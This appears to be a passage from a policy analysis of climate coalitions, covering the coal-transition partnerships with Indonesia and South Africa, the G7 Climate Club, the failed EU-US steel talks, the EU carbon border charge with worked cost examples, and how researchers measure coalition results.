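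Indonesian policy makes it expensive to close coal plants early. PLN's contracts, which can run for 30 years, often require it to pay for electricity it does not need. Coal miners have to sell to power plants at fixed prices below the market rate, which makes coal power look cheap. Java has had too much generating capacity for years, so PLN could probably do without some coal power but would still have to pay for it.

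Closing an older plant costs less, but it achieves less if the plant was near the end of its life anyway. Donors get the most additional benefit from closing plants that would otherwise run for decades, but the owners of those plants need the most compensation.

South Africa closed a coal plant, Komati, in late 2022. But according to Ntombifuthi Tshabalala, an economist Molelekwa interviewed, nobody had planned beforehand to create other jobs nearby. Germany now supports small businesses around the site. Komati's closure advanced the goal of shutting coal plants, but it also shows how a closure can fail to protect the people who depend on the plant.

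### Debt, conditions and control

The recipients' most persistent complaint is that they were offered loans. South African President Cyril Ramaphosa said in 2022 that the grant component was not enough (Engineering News, *Beyond $8.5bn*, 2022). The donors responded by more than doubling the grants, to $713 million by late 2023. In Indonesia, grants make up only 2.6% of the money. One interviewee told Daley and Lawrie that the state would have to "pay twice", once to close the old plants and again to buy electricity from the new ones.

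Donors also attached conditions to the money or reserved it for particular projects. This applied to over half of the funds for Indonesia and around 20% of those for Vietnam. Each donor works through its own agencies, which have their own rules, so recipients have to negotiate with many lenders separately. The Indonesian partnership alone has 50 funding packages.

Some opponents saw the whole programme as foreign interference. Gwede Mantashe, South Africa's minister for mineral resources, called the just transition a foreign concept, although South Africans had designed the partnership. Csanadi and Helmeci write that distrust over the terms was also one reason talks on a similar deal with India failed.

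The donors reply that money is available but projects are not ready. In 2024 they said that most of the unspent money for South Africa was in loans that depended on "a pipeline of investable projects". Officials in the recipient countries say much the same. Neil Cole, the financing manager of South Africa's programme, told Molelekwa that the country had enough capital but too few well-prepared projects. Many of its municipalities cannot borrow because lenders doubt they would be repaid.

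In Indonesia, Airlangga blamed the difficulty of agreeing contracts with PLN. The head of the partnership's secretariat, Paul Butarbutar, has also pointed to uncertain regulation, slow permits and the terms of the finance.

Both sides are probably right. Unreliable regulation would slow investment whoever paid for it. But some of the work, such as retraining miners and shutting power stations, would produce no revenue to repay a loan, however well officials prepared it. A package with so few grants was therefore better suited to building solar farms than to closing coal plants.

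### Whether paying worked better than asking

The partnerships obtained more specific promises than the pledge coalitions. Each of the four countries has its own target, and South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam also published detailed investment plans. Methane pledge members, by contrast, never divided their shared target among themselves, and the G20 never defined which subsidies count as inefficient.

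It is harder to show that the money changed what they did. South Africa has reformed its electricity law and prepared a competitive power market. Pfunzo Mudau, an adviser at the think tank E3G, says South Africa led the reforms and the donors supported them. But power cuts had badly damaged the economy and helped end the governing party's majority in 2024, so the government had strong reasons to act anyway. The donors accept that South Africa will miss the more ambitious end of its 2030 emissions target range, though it may stay below 420 million tonnes.

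The evidence from Indonesia is less encouraging. IHRB's *Submission to the Indonesian JETP Secretariat on the JETP Progress Report* credits the partnership with helping to bring about several regulations, including a 2022 decree that restricts new coal plants. But the statement that launched the partnership already cited the decree, so the partnership could have influenced it only through the negotiations before the launch.

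The Indonesian targets also leave out coal plants that supply factories directly. The capacity of these plants grew from 2.3 gigawatts in 2014 to 11.2 in 2023, mainly to process nickel. CREA's *No clear plan to rein in coal*, an energy research group's response to the partnership's 2025 progress report, finds no enforceable plan to phase them out. Indonesia could therefore meet its target for the public grid while its total coal emissions rose.

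Payments can also give governments the wrong incentives. Tata Mustasya, who directs the Indonesian nonprofit SUSTAIN, told Mongabay that a carbon tax and higher coal levies would make coal plants less valuable and so cheaper to retire. Indonesia has repeatedly postponed its carbon tax. Its own policies keep the cost of closing plants high while it waits for foreign donors to pay, and those donors expect Indonesia to contribute.

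This is weak evidence against side payments in general, because the donors paid far less than the modelling study discussed earlier assumed. By the rough estimate above, the offer to South Africa was worth little more than $1 billion in grants and interest savings, spread over several years. That seems to have been enough to get the government to write a plan and to help with reforms it already had reasons to make, but it was far too little to buy out a coal industry.

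## The G7 Climate Club, 2021 to 2026

The Climate Club shares a name with the clubs that Nordhaus and other economists had modelled, but almost none of their features. Olaf Scholz began promoting it in 2021, when he was Germany's finance minister, starting with the idea of a common carbon price. G7 leaders agreed to set it up in June 2022, when Scholz was chancellor and Germany held the G7 presidency. The club that opened in December 2023 is a forum where governments discuss how to make steel and cement with lower emissions, and it has neither a carbon price nor a tariff on non-members.

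### How the carbon price disappeared

The early concept put much more emphasis on a uniform carbon price among members, according to Clean Energy Wire's *G7 establish climate club with focus on industry decarbonisation* (2022). Such a price would have reduced carbon leakage within the group.

At the June 2022 summit in Elmau, Scholz told reporters that countries with different climate strategies should not "work against each other". The Daily Star's *G7 to launch 'climate club'* still mentioned common carbon pricing standards and a shared definition of green hydrogen as ways to avoid this. But the G7 (2022) statement refers to explicit carbon pricing only once, as one of several policies whose effects members would learn to compare. The G7's *Terms of Reference for the Climate Club* (2022), which the leaders endorsed that December, covers both "price-based and non-price-based" policies and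 includes no request for members to adopt a carbon price.

The main reason was that the United States had no national carbon price and no plans for one. Clean Energy Wire reported that this had made the idea seem unrealistic.

Trade law was probably another reason. Both G7 documents commit the club to complying with international rules, and a penalty tariff like the one Nordhaus proposed would have conflicted with the WTO's rule on equal treatment.

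The founders also did not want to look like seven rich countries making rules for everyone else, so they declared the club open to any country committed to the Paris Agreement. Mats Engström of the European Council on Foreign Relations thought much remained to be done to make it "really inclusive", according to Clean Energy Wire's *G7 say they won't compromise climate goals*. Germany then recruited developing countries to make the membership more representative. So even if the US Congress had passed a carbon tax, the G7 would still have had to choose between strict rules and broad membership.

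### What members promise

The terms of reference divide the work into three pillars:

- **Climate policy.** Members compare the effects of their policies, discuss the risk of carbon leakage and look for better ways to measure industrial emissions.
- **Industry.** They seek common definitions of near-zero-emission materials and try to expand the market for them, starting with steel and cement.
- **Assistance.** They help developing countries find money and expertise for cleaner industry. Giving any is voluntary.

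A government that joins the club signals its commitment to carry out the Paris Agreement, aim for net-zero emissions around mid-century and cut industrial emissions faster. It does not have to meet an emission target for its steel or cement industry, and it faces no penalty under the club's terms for doing nothing. Members will, for example, "discuss and explore working towards possible actions" on measuring emissions.

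One clause that could matter more lets some members go ahead with a joint activity without the support of the others, so a few governments could agree on a binding steel standard inside the club. But for now, the club most resembles the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, which also offers expertise and contacts and requires little of its members.

### From 36 members to 47

Thirty-five countries and the European Union launched the club on 1 December 2023 at COP28 in Dubai. It claimed to represent 55% of the world economy, according to Down To Earth's *COP28*. Germany and Chile became its co-chairs, and all the members approve the budget and work programme. The OECD and the IEA had been running an interim secretariat since mid-2023, according to Lockwood and Pastor's *Accelerating industrial decarbonisation* (2024).

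The club had 38 members by May 2024 and 46 by June 2025. Mexico became the 47th that November. China had still not joined. The 55% figure understates this gap, because China makes about half of the world's steel and cement. Even if every member adopted the same definition of clean steel, it would apply to less than half of the world's steel production unless China used it too.

### Definitions, principles and a market pledge

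A common definition would be useful because the same steel can look clean or dirty depending on which emissions a country counts. Suppose a steel mill emits 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide for every tonne of steel, its electricity supplier emits another 0.4, and its ore and coal suppliers emit 0.2. A country that counts only the mill's own emissions will report 1.5 tonnes, and one that counts them all will report 2.1. If a buyer sets a limit of 1.8 tonnes, the steel passes under the first method and fails under the second.

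Scholz made this work a priority at the launch, but progress has been slow. *Climate club politics* (Unger, 2026), a review of 136 publications, reports that there is still no binding common definition of decarbonised steel and no common rule for measuring its carbon content. Several other groups, including one under the Clean Energy Ministerial, are working on the same problem.

At COP30 in November 2025, the members pledged to increase the market share of low-emission steel and cement, but gave no figure. Schneider (2025), in *Keynote on the Climate Club*, said that members were working towards "potentially setting" a numerical target by COP31, which is more cautious than the "plan to set production targets" that Argus Media's *Cop* (2025) reported. It isn't clear that they have set one. Governments at COP31 launched an initiative to speed up investment in cleaner steel, cement and other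 industrial products, according to allAfrica (2026).

The work on comparing policies has moved towards reporting rules. A company that sells in several countries may have to calculate its emissions differently for each, and the members want to agree on common elements to reduce this burden, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Meeting in Bonn* (2025).

In September 2025 the club also published voluntary principles on carbon leakage, with Britain and Turkey leading the work. The principles call for more transparent emissions reporting and for governments to accept that countries will pursue different climate policies. This is close to the opposite of the original plan, in which members would have avoided leakage by adopting the same policy.

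### Matching countries with money

The club's most practical product is the Global Matchmaking Platform, which opened at COP29 in 2024 and is run by the UN's industrial development agency. It connects developing countries with organisations that can fund or advise on cleaner industry. For example, it has helped governments write plans for their steel and cement industries and study which kinds of waste could replace conventional fuel in cement kilns.

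Schneider reported that the platform had supported nine countries in the past year and identified 20 project matches. A match is only an introduction, so the number of matches is weak evidence of how many projects will go ahead.

The club mapped existing assistance and found that industry in developing countries had not received the attention it needed, according to the OECD's *Mobilising private capital for industry decarbonisation* (2024). At COP29, Germany, Britain and the Climate Investment Funds, which provide cheap finance to developing countries, pledged $1.3 billion. A year later, Germany, Britain and a partner organisation announced €30 million to prepare projects for investors.

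The head of the Climate Investment Funds said the first seven partner countries might receive up to $250 million in concessional capital, which could attract ten times as much from other sources. The donors behind the Just Energy Transition Partnerships also hoped to attract private money, but it has not arrived on the scale they expected.

The OECD has written a financial toolkit for governments and companies designing such deals. CIJ Europe's *OECD presents toolkit to finance industrial decarbonisation under climate club initiative* (2025) reports that the first version, from March 2025, analysed 28 instruments, grouped into economic instruments, tools for reducing investors' risk, and financing. The OECD's *Climate Club Financial Toolkit 2026 Update* (2026) adds case studies and new economic assessments for cement, steel and petrochemicals. The toolkit is available to everyone, so it gives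 no country a reason to join the club.

### Whether any member changed a policy

There is no clear public evidence that any member has changed a policy because of the club, but this doesn't prove that none has. The club is only three years old, and a government that borrowed an idea at one of the club's meetings might never mention it.

Unger's review gives some reason for doubt, though it does not evaluate this club in particular. Unger finds that existing climate clubs are good at raising awareness, exchanging technical knowledge and supporting policymakers, but finds little evidence that they speed up climate policy. The review cites Forner and Díaz's study of 93 climate alliances, in which concrete or numerical goals were rare. Unger also suggests that the word "club" raises false expectations and recommends using it less.

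If the club changes policy, the first signs will probably appear in countries that use the matching platform. Turkey, for instance, might adopt better emissions reporting after getting advice. But the EU now charges for the carbon in imported steel, so Turkish steelmakers also need to report their emissions to sell there. It would therefore be hard to say how much of the change was due to the club.

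### The European and American attempt at a steel club

While the G7 was removing the penalties from its club, two of the club's founders, the United States and the EU, were negotiating a separate agreement that would have included penalties, the Global Arrangement on Sustainable Steel and Aluminium. It grew out of a trade dispute that began in 2018, when the first Trump administration put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, including metal from the EU, and the EU retaliated.

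In October 2021 the two sides agreed on a truce. The United States let in European metal duty-free up to a volume based on past trade, and the EU suspended its own tariffs, according to Eurometal's *US, EU extend negotiations on global steel, aluminum pact* (2023). They gave themselves two years to negotiate a permanent agreement.

The *Global Arrangement on Sustainable Steel and Aluminum GSA Overview* describes a proposed arrangement that the EU and the United States would start and other countries could join later. Members would hold their steel and aluminium industries to common emissions standards and limit production. They would trade with one another on easier terms and put tariffs on metal from countries whose producers emitted more carbon. The arrangement would have been a club in the strict sense, though for only two products.

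The talks missed their deadline. After an October 2023 summit in Washington, the two governments claimed "substantial progress" and gave themselves two more months, according to E3G's *Re-Greening the Global Steel Arrangement* (2023). In late November, EUROFER's *Global Arrangement* (2023) said the governments were still far from agreement. EUROFER represents European steelmakers, who wanted a deal. Unger writes that the talks, which lasted until 2024, came close to producing a definition of clean steel and a tax on imports above an emissions threshold. That account seems generous, given EUROFER's assessment in November 2023.

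### Why the steel talks stalled

The biggest difficulty was that the EU and the United States wanted to charge for carbon in different ways. The EU already had a carbon price at home and was extending it to imports. The United States did not, and wanted to put a tariff on dirtier foreign metal without charging its own producers for carbon.

Suppose a tonne of steel costs $700 and producing it emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide. With a carbon price of $80 a tonne at home and at the border, a domestic mill and a foreign mill would each pay $160. With a 25% tariff and no domestic carbon price, the foreign mill would pay $175 and the domestic mill nothing. The second approach is much harder to defend at the WTO, and the EU did not want to break rules it expected other countries to follow. The EU also wanted a permanent end to the American tariffs, while the United States wanted its exporters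 exempt from the EU's carbon charge.

The two governments wanted one agreement to both cut emissions and counter excess Chinese production, which was pushing down prices. A clean new mill in China could meet the carbon standard and still add to the glut. According to Unger, the United States wanted to keep China out, whereas the EU may have hoped that China would make cleaner steel to keep its access to both markets. S&P Global reported that by mid-2024, European trade associations wanted the negotiators to deal with excess capacity first.

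Kustova (2023), in *US-EU negotiations on sustainable steel and aluminium showed little progress*, thought a deal would require large concessions that neither side would make. But Tucker, a trade expert, argued in Fastmarkets' *EU, US fail to reach agreement on Global Arrangement* that the governments could "certainly" have reached one, given their political mandate and the accommodations the EU had offered. In 2025 the second Trump administration put tariffs back on European steel and aluminium, with no carbon standard attached.

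The EU and the United States are, with China, the largest markets for steel, so if their talks had succeeded, exporters everywhere might have had to follow their definition of clean steel. Unger warns that this would have raised a question of legitimacy, because many of those exporters are in developing countries that had no part in the talks.

### The G7 without climate change

The G7 has since moved away from the subject. France held the presidency in 2026, and the environment ministers met in Paris that April. The published outcomes (G7, 2026) cover finance for nature, protected seas, illegal fishing, desertification and water pollution. They include a partnership to protect buildings from natural hazards, but they do not mention climate change.

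The most likely explanation is that France wanted a text the United States would accept. France was still interested in climate policy, since it pressed for near-zero methane emissions from oil and gas at COP31 seven months later. The Climate Club can continue without the G7, because Germany and Chile lead it and the OECD and the IEA do most of the routine work. But its members would find it much harder to add a carbon price or a tariff while the United States, the G7's largest economy, opposes climate policy altogether.

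## The EU carbon border charge, 2019 to 2026

While the G7 was giving up on a common carbon price, the EU was preparing to charge for the carbon in its imports. It needed only the consent of its own governments and parliament, not an agreement with the United States or China. It had also run a carbon market since 2005. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) has applied since January 2026 to iron and steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen.

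Unlike the penalty tariff in Nordhaus's club, the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) bases its charge on a foreign steel mill's own emissions, regardless of which climate agreements its government has signed. Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland are exempt because they belong to the EU's carbon market or have linked their own to it, which makes them almost members of a club. Other governments can lower their exporters' bills by pricing carbon at home, because the EU subtracts any carbon price the producer has already paid. Supporters hope this will spread carbon pricing, so the CBAM is a rare test of whether access to a large market can change outsiders' climate policy.

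### How the EU calculates the charge

EU power stations and factories must hand in a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Power companies generally buy theirs, but steel mills and other factories with foreign competitors have received most of theirs free. The EU created the border charge to replace these free permits, as Neder (2026) explains in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, written for the think tank Sandbag.

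An importer calculates its bill in four steps:

1. It finds the product's embedded emissions, the carbon dioxide released in making the product and its main inputs. Accredited verifiers check the producer's figures. Without verified figures, the importer has to use a default value, which is often much higher.
2. It subtracts an allowance for the free permits that EU firms still get. This is a benchmark for the product multiplied by a percentage, which is 97.5% in 2026 and falls to zero in 2034. EU firms lose their free permits on the same schedule.
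3. It multiplies the remaining tonnes by the price of a CBAM certificate, which is the average price of EU permits at auction.
4. It deducts any carbon price the producer has paid abroad.

EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* gives this as a formula. If E is the embedded emissions, B the benchmark, F the percentage, P the certificate price and C the carbon price already paid per tonne of product, then:

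charge = (E − B × F) × P − C

### The bill for a tonne of steel

JSW, an Indian steelmaker, says that making its hot-rolled coil emits 1.8 to 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, according to SMM's *Asian mills accelerate CBAM compliance as EU carbon costs reshape steel trade* (2026). A benchmark of about 1.37 tonnes gives an allowance of 1.34 tonnes, which leaves 0.66 tonnes to pay for at the higher emissions figure. The certificate price was €82.32 in the third quarter of 2026, up from about €75 in the first two quarters, according to Crane's *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro* (2026). At the third-quarter price, the charge is about €55 per tonne of steel.

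If India charged €10 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, the producer would pay €20 at home and the EU would charge €20 less. But if India gave the producer free permits for 90% of its emissions, the producer would pay €2 and the EU would deduct only €2.

| Carbon price in the exporting country | Charge in 2026 | Charge in 2034, at the same certificate price |
|---|---|---|
| None | €55 | €165 |
| €10, with no free permits | €35 | €145 |
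| €10, with 90% of permits free | €53 | €163 |

By this formula, a foreign carbon price of about €27 would cancel the charge on this steel in 2026, but by 2034 the foreign price would have to match the EU's.

Poor emissions records can add more to an importer's bill than the lack of a carbon price in the exporting country. The default emissions value for Indian coil is 4.7 tonnes, so an importer without verified figures would owe about €277 for the same tonne of steel.

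### From proposal to first payment

The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced the idea in December 2019 as part of its Green Deal. The charge has arrived slowly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | The Commission proposes the law |
| May 2023 | EU governments and the European Parliament complete its adoption |
| October 2023 | Importers start reporting emissions, without paying |
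| October 2025 | A simplification exempts small importers |
| January 2026 | Imports start to incur the charge |
| February 2027 | Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale |
| September 2027 | Importers must hand in those certificates |
| January 2028 | The charge extends to 417 more products, under a provisional deal |
| 2034 | The allowance for free permits ends |

Importers have therefore owed money since January 2026, but none has yet bought a certificate. Mondaq's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism CBAM first release of CBAM certificate price* puts the penalty for missing the first deadline, 30 September 2027, at €100 a tonne. Any effect on other countries so far has come from governments and companies preparing to pay.

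The 2025 simplification exempted companies that import less than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year, but the exemption does not apply to electricity or hydrogen. It freed about 90% of importers from the paperwork while keeping about 99% of the emissions covered.

A manufacturer outside the EU could avoid the charge by turning steel into a simple part before shipping it. On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 such "downstream" products, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). This would raise the value of imports subject to the charge from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. Makers of cars and farm machinery asked for a slower introduction because they would need emissions data from many suppliers for a machine with hundreds of components.

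The same deal includes an "emergency brake". According to an analyst cited by Silva (2026) in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, the EU could exempt a product if its price stayed 62% above the five-year average for six months, and for no more than one year in ten. The Parliament had rejected the brake in September. Earlier in the year there was pressure to suspend the charge on fertilisers, but the climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, ruled this out in March, according to Sandbag's *April newsletter* (2026). Strict conditions also matter abroad, because a government has less reason to start a carbon market if it expects the EU to drop the charge whenever prices rise.

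Changes to the EU's own carbon market may be a bigger threat to the charge. In July 2026 the Commission proposed giving EU industry more free permits, and the Parliament's lead negotiator, Peter Liese, made a similar proposal in September. *EU ETS amendments* (Neder 2026) criticises both proposals for making the system less ambitious. If EU firms keep more free permits, the EU would have to either give importers a larger allowance too or charge foreign producers for emissions that its own producers don't pay for.

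### Why the deduction might spread carbon prices

In the example with a €10 carbon price, the Indian producer pays €55 with or without the Indian carbon price, but with it, €20 goes to the Indian treasury instead of the EU. For steel sold to Europe, a carbon price therefore gives the exporter's government revenue at no extra cost to the exporter.

Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that a foreign carbon price can be deducted from the EU charge only if it is mandatory and applies to goods sold at home as well as exports, so a government can't charge only for the steel it sends to Europe. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of steel, emits 2 tonnes of CO2 for each, and sells 8 tonnes of the steel to the EU. A carbon price of €10 per tonne of CO2 would cost its steelmakers €20,000, of which only €160 would replace money they would otherwise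 owe the EU. If the country sold half its steel to the EU, half the cost would replace the charge.

China is close to the first case. Neder estimates that under the current rules it sells the EU 0.8% of the flat steel it makes. The incentive is much stronger for a country like Turkey. It is the second-largest exporter of covered goods to the EU by tonnage, according to Oral (2026), in *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*.

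Companies can also cut the bill more easily by sending their cleanest products to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere, a practice known as resource shuffling. Neder calculates that Chinese exports would incur €1.4 billion a year in charges by 2034 if their emissions matched the country's average. If China sent only its lowest-carbon products, the bill would fall to about €300 million. Because the end of free permits should also push up prices inside the EU, Chinese exporters would gain €147 million overall. China's total emissions would not have to fall. The December deal gives the Commission more power against resource shuffling, but it is hard to forbid companies from selling their cleanest steel to the customers that pay most for it.

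### Five countries that responded

Turkey, India, China, Brazil and Britain have all created or extended a carbon market since the EU announced the charge. The charge may have contributed, but several of these plans are older than the charge.

| Country | What it adopted | Earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Climate law with an emissions trading system, July 2025 | Emissions monitoring rules in the 2010s |
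| India | Carbon credit trading scheme, 2023 | Trading in energy savings since 2012 |
| China | Extension of its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, 2025 | National plan in 2017, after regional pilots |
| Brazil | Emissions trading law, December 2024 | A 2009 law that foresaw a carbon market |
| Britain | Own carbon market in 2021; own border charge from January 2027 | Part of the EU carbon market since 2005 |

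Evidence of EU influence is strongest in Turkey. Its government published a Green Deal action plan in July 2021, two days after the Commission proposed the CBAM, and one of the plan's main subjects was preparing for the border charge. The Commission now lists Turkey's emissions trading system among those whose costs importers can deduct from the charge. Turkey had already built up its emissions monitoring, so it might have started a carbon market eventually, but the threat to its exports probably determined when it did.

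India has protested against the charge more than almost any other country, but it has also adopted a carbon market. Its scheme sets each factory a target for emissions per unit of output. A factory that beats its target earns credits, and one that misses has to buy them. The EU deducts carbon payments under such schemes from its charge, but only what a producer has actually paid. A producer that emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel against a target of 1.9 would buy credits for just 0.1 tonnes, which at €10 a credit would reduce its EU charge by €1 per tonne of steel. The scheme grew out of India's older market in energy savings, so its adoption is weak evidence that the EU charge prompted India to act.

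The timing of China's carbon market expansion is consistent with EU influence, because the three industries that joined in 2025 all make goods that the EU charges for. The expansion added about 1,500 companies and 3 billion tonnes of emissions, according to Eco-Business' *Asian carbon border levy the ‘lowest-cost pathway’ to decarbonise heavy industries*. But China had planned to include heavy industry since 2017, and the EU buys too little Chinese steel for the charge alone to justify a carbon price on the whole industry. Chinese companies receive most of their permits free. Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026) reports that only permits they bought can count towards the deduction from the EU charge, and Neder expects the discount to be very small.

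Brazil passed its carbon market law three years after the EU proposed the border charge, but Eco-Business' *Can the Global South align the world's carbon markets?* reports that the market will not open until 2030. Until then, Brazilian exporters will have no domestic carbon price to deduct from the EU charge.

Britain was already willing to price carbon, but the EU's example seems to have influenced its trade policy. If high-carbon steel faces a charge in Rotterdam but not in Hull, foreign mills have a reason to send it to Hull, so a border charge in one market gives neighbouring markets a reason to adopt their own. Britain will introduce its charge in January 2027, at rates that will cost importers much less than the EU's, according to *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026). Britain and the EU also agreed in May 2025 to work towards linking their carbon markets,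 which would allow them to exempt each other's goods from their border charges. Norway and Iceland will apply the EU's charge to their own imports from January 2027.

Carbon pricing has also been spreading in countries that export little to the EU. IISD's *Carbon Market Insights* counts 43 carbon taxes and 38 trading systems, which cover over 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. A new carbon market in a country that exports to Europe therefore does not by itself show that the CBAM worked.

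Carbon Market Watch's *EU’s CBAM will help Asian economies step up their carbon market ambitions* (2025) is more confident, citing Chinese and South Korean plans to strengthen their carbon prices and arguing that the EU charge adds pressure. But the group's *Carbon pricing trends in Asia* (2026) calls the charge's overall impact on Asian exporters limited. It estimates that South Korean products would incur charges of $619 million a year from 2034, or 1.74% of the value of the traded goods. Carbon Market Watch campaigns for stronger carbon pricing, so it has a reason to reassure Asian governments that the charge is affordable and to tell Europeans that it is effective. A cost that small could still influence a government already considering a carbon market, but it seems unlikely to persuade one that was opposed.

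The CBAM has probably brought some carbon markets forward, above all Turkey's, and affected which industries they cover. There is little sign yet that it has raised the carbon price that foreign producers pay. The deduction rules came out only in November 2026, so governments have had almost no time to adapt. If the incentive works, exporters' governments should start giving out fewer free permits in the industries that sell most to Europe.

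Even then, the direct effect on emissions may be modest, as it was for the border taxes that Farrokhi and Lashkaripour simulated.

### Protests and the EU's replies

India, South Africa and other developing countries object that the EU imposed the charge without negotiating it. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) describes steady protest since 2023, which intensified at COP30 in Brazil in November 2025, where some governments called for a permanent forum on climate-related trade measures. The CBAM also added to EU import rules on deforestation, supply chains and methane, which exporters in poor countries experience as a growing set of conditions written by others.

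The EU answers the charge of protectionism by saying that it asks foreign producers to pay only what its own producers pay. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* explains that the Commission ties the certificate price to the auction price for this reason. This answer is fair if EU firms lose their free permits on schedule.

It is a weaker answer to the complaint about fairness. Under the UN climate convention, rich countries accepted that they should do more than poor ones, because they caused more of the problem and have more money. The CBAM applies the same carbon price to a tonne of steel from India as to a tonne from Germany, and the EU and its members keep the revenue. The EU could answer this objection by returning the money to poorer exporting countries for cleaner industry, but its governments would have to give up income they expect to use themselves.

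### The WTO and requests for exemptions

In May 2025, Russia requested consultations with the EU, the first step in a formal WTO dispute. The legal argument depends on two rules. The EU must treat imports no worse than its own goods, and it must treat similar goods from different WTO members equally. Whether the charge meets the first rule depends largely on whether the adjustment for free permits gives importers the same relief that EU producers get. Under the second rule, a critic could argue that steel from two countries is the same product even if one mill emitted more.

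If a panel found a breach, the EU could still rely on an exception for measures that conserve exhaustible natural resources. It would have to show that it was not discriminating arbitrarily between countries or disguising protectionism as climate policy. The deduction for foreign carbon prices helps its case because it takes account of what other governments do. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019, but the losing side can still appeal to it, so a final ruling may never come.

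Exempting a country as a favour would also be risky for the EU, because it needs to avoid arbitrary discrimination. The United States, which has no national carbon price, has pressed for easier treatment. In a joint statement in August 2025, the Commission promised to work on more flexibility in applying the charge, citing American concerns about small and medium-sized companies. The 50-tonne exemption helps some of these companies, but it is available to importers of goods from any country.

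India also wanted relief from the charge as part of its trade agreement with the EU, on which the two sides concluded talks in January 2026. According to the Indian government, the EU promised to extend to India any flexibility it gives another country. If the EU exempted the United States, India would therefore probably demand the same treatment immediately. This probably strengthens the charge, because it gives the EU more reason to refuse exemptions.

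### What it costs poor exporters

Unlike Nordhaus's club, the law has no general exemption for the poorest countries, but the EU has offered them technical help instead. A full exemption could encourage companies to move dirty factories to the exempt countries, although few investors would build a steel mill just to use a loophole that the EU could close.

The total sums are small for most poor countries, which sell the EU little steel or aluminium. But the system is harder on small producers, because a verifier's visit costs roughly the same whether a mill exports 500 tonnes or 500,000. In the example above, the producer without verified figures paid five times as much. Neder finds that below 550 tonnes of flat steel a year, a Chinese exporter may do better to accept the default value than to collect its own data. Such an exporter gains nothing at the EU border from cutting its emissions,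 because the default value stays the same.

Some poor countries could benefit from the charge. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report notes that places with cheap renewable electricity could attract energy-intensive industry, since their products would face a lower charge than competitors' would. To attract that industry, these countries need affordable loans, reliable power grids and people who can measure emissions, and the countries most worried about the charge often have the least of these.

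### A coalition of carbon markets

At COP30 in November 2025, Brazil, China and the EU launched the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets. In a compliance market, companies are legally required to take part, unlike the voluntary market for carbon offsets. The coalition offers a place to negotiate some of what the EU had decided alone. On its website, it describes a voluntary effort to bring national carbon markets and their methods for measuring emissions closer together.

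The coalition had 13 members and 34 observers by November 2026, according to Xinhua. South Korea and Indonesia joined at COP31, where the coalition adopted a declaration and divided the work of its secretariat. China leads on technical guidance, Brazil on administration and the EU on relations with outsiders. Working groups will cover carbon market design, emissions measurement and the use of offsets. WRI, a research organisation that observed the coalition's September meeting in Wuhan, called for more developing countries to take part (WRI 2026).

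Because its leadership is shared, the coalition is more likely than the Major Economies Forum was to survive any one government losing interest. It could also help fairly soon by getting the EU and China to measure a steel mill's emissions in the same way. A Chinese exporter would then need only one set of figures, and the two governments would have less to argue about at the border.

But the coalition sets no minimum carbon price and doesn't exempt its members from the CBAM, so a country that wants to protect its exporters gains little by joining. The EU also hasn't handed any of its decisions to the coalition. The Commission alone wrote the rules on which foreign carbon prices exporters could deduct, and exporters learned what those rules were in the same week that the coalition adopted its declaration.

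## How researchers measure what climate coalitions achieve

Turkey might have started a carbon market even without the EU's border charge, and researchers face the same uncertainty about the results of almost every climate coalition. The methods that are easiest to apply to hundreds of coalitions are the least useful for measuring additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the coalition.

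### Baselines, overlaps and missing reports

Suppose a country would emit 100 million tonnes in 2030 under its current policies. Its NDC promises to cut this to 80 million, and the country then joins a coalition whose target would cut it to 75 million. The coalition's target would reduce emissions by 25 million tonnes compared with current policies, but by only 5 million compared with the NDC. If the government had already planned to reach 75 million, the target would add no further reduction.

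Using the NDC as the baseline avoids counting the same cut twice, but it can understate what the coalition achieved. If other members persuaded the government to write a stronger NDC, the baseline already includes the extra cuts, so the coalition gets no credit for them.

Coalitions also overlap. Four of the initiatives that Britain promoted at the 2021 Glasgow conference cover electricity, so a government that closes one coal plant could count the closure as progress for all four.

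Missing reports also make success rates uncertain. If 60 out of 100 initiatives publish results and 45 of those are on track, the success rate is 75% when researchers exclude the other 40 and 45% when they count them as failures. The true rate is probably in between, because some initiatives stop reporting when they have finished their work, but those with poor results have more reason to stop. Self-reports can also mislead. For instance, seven G20 members reported that they had no inefficient fossil fuel subsidies.

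### Counting what initiatives produce

The simplest method is to check whether an initiative produces what it was set up to produce. In *Global Climate Action 2022*, Kuramochi, Chan and colleagues did this for 601 international initiatives launched since 2013, many of which include companies and cities as well as governments. They listed each initiative's functions, such as training or setting standards, and looked for matching outputs. An initiative that promised training courses and a public campaign but ran only the courses would score about half.

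About 60% of the initiatives had produced nothing relevant to their functions, but the study classed 85% as active. The two figures are compatible because an initiative whose target date was still in the future could count as active even if it had done little so far. The study treated initiatives with no output for two years in a row as inactive.

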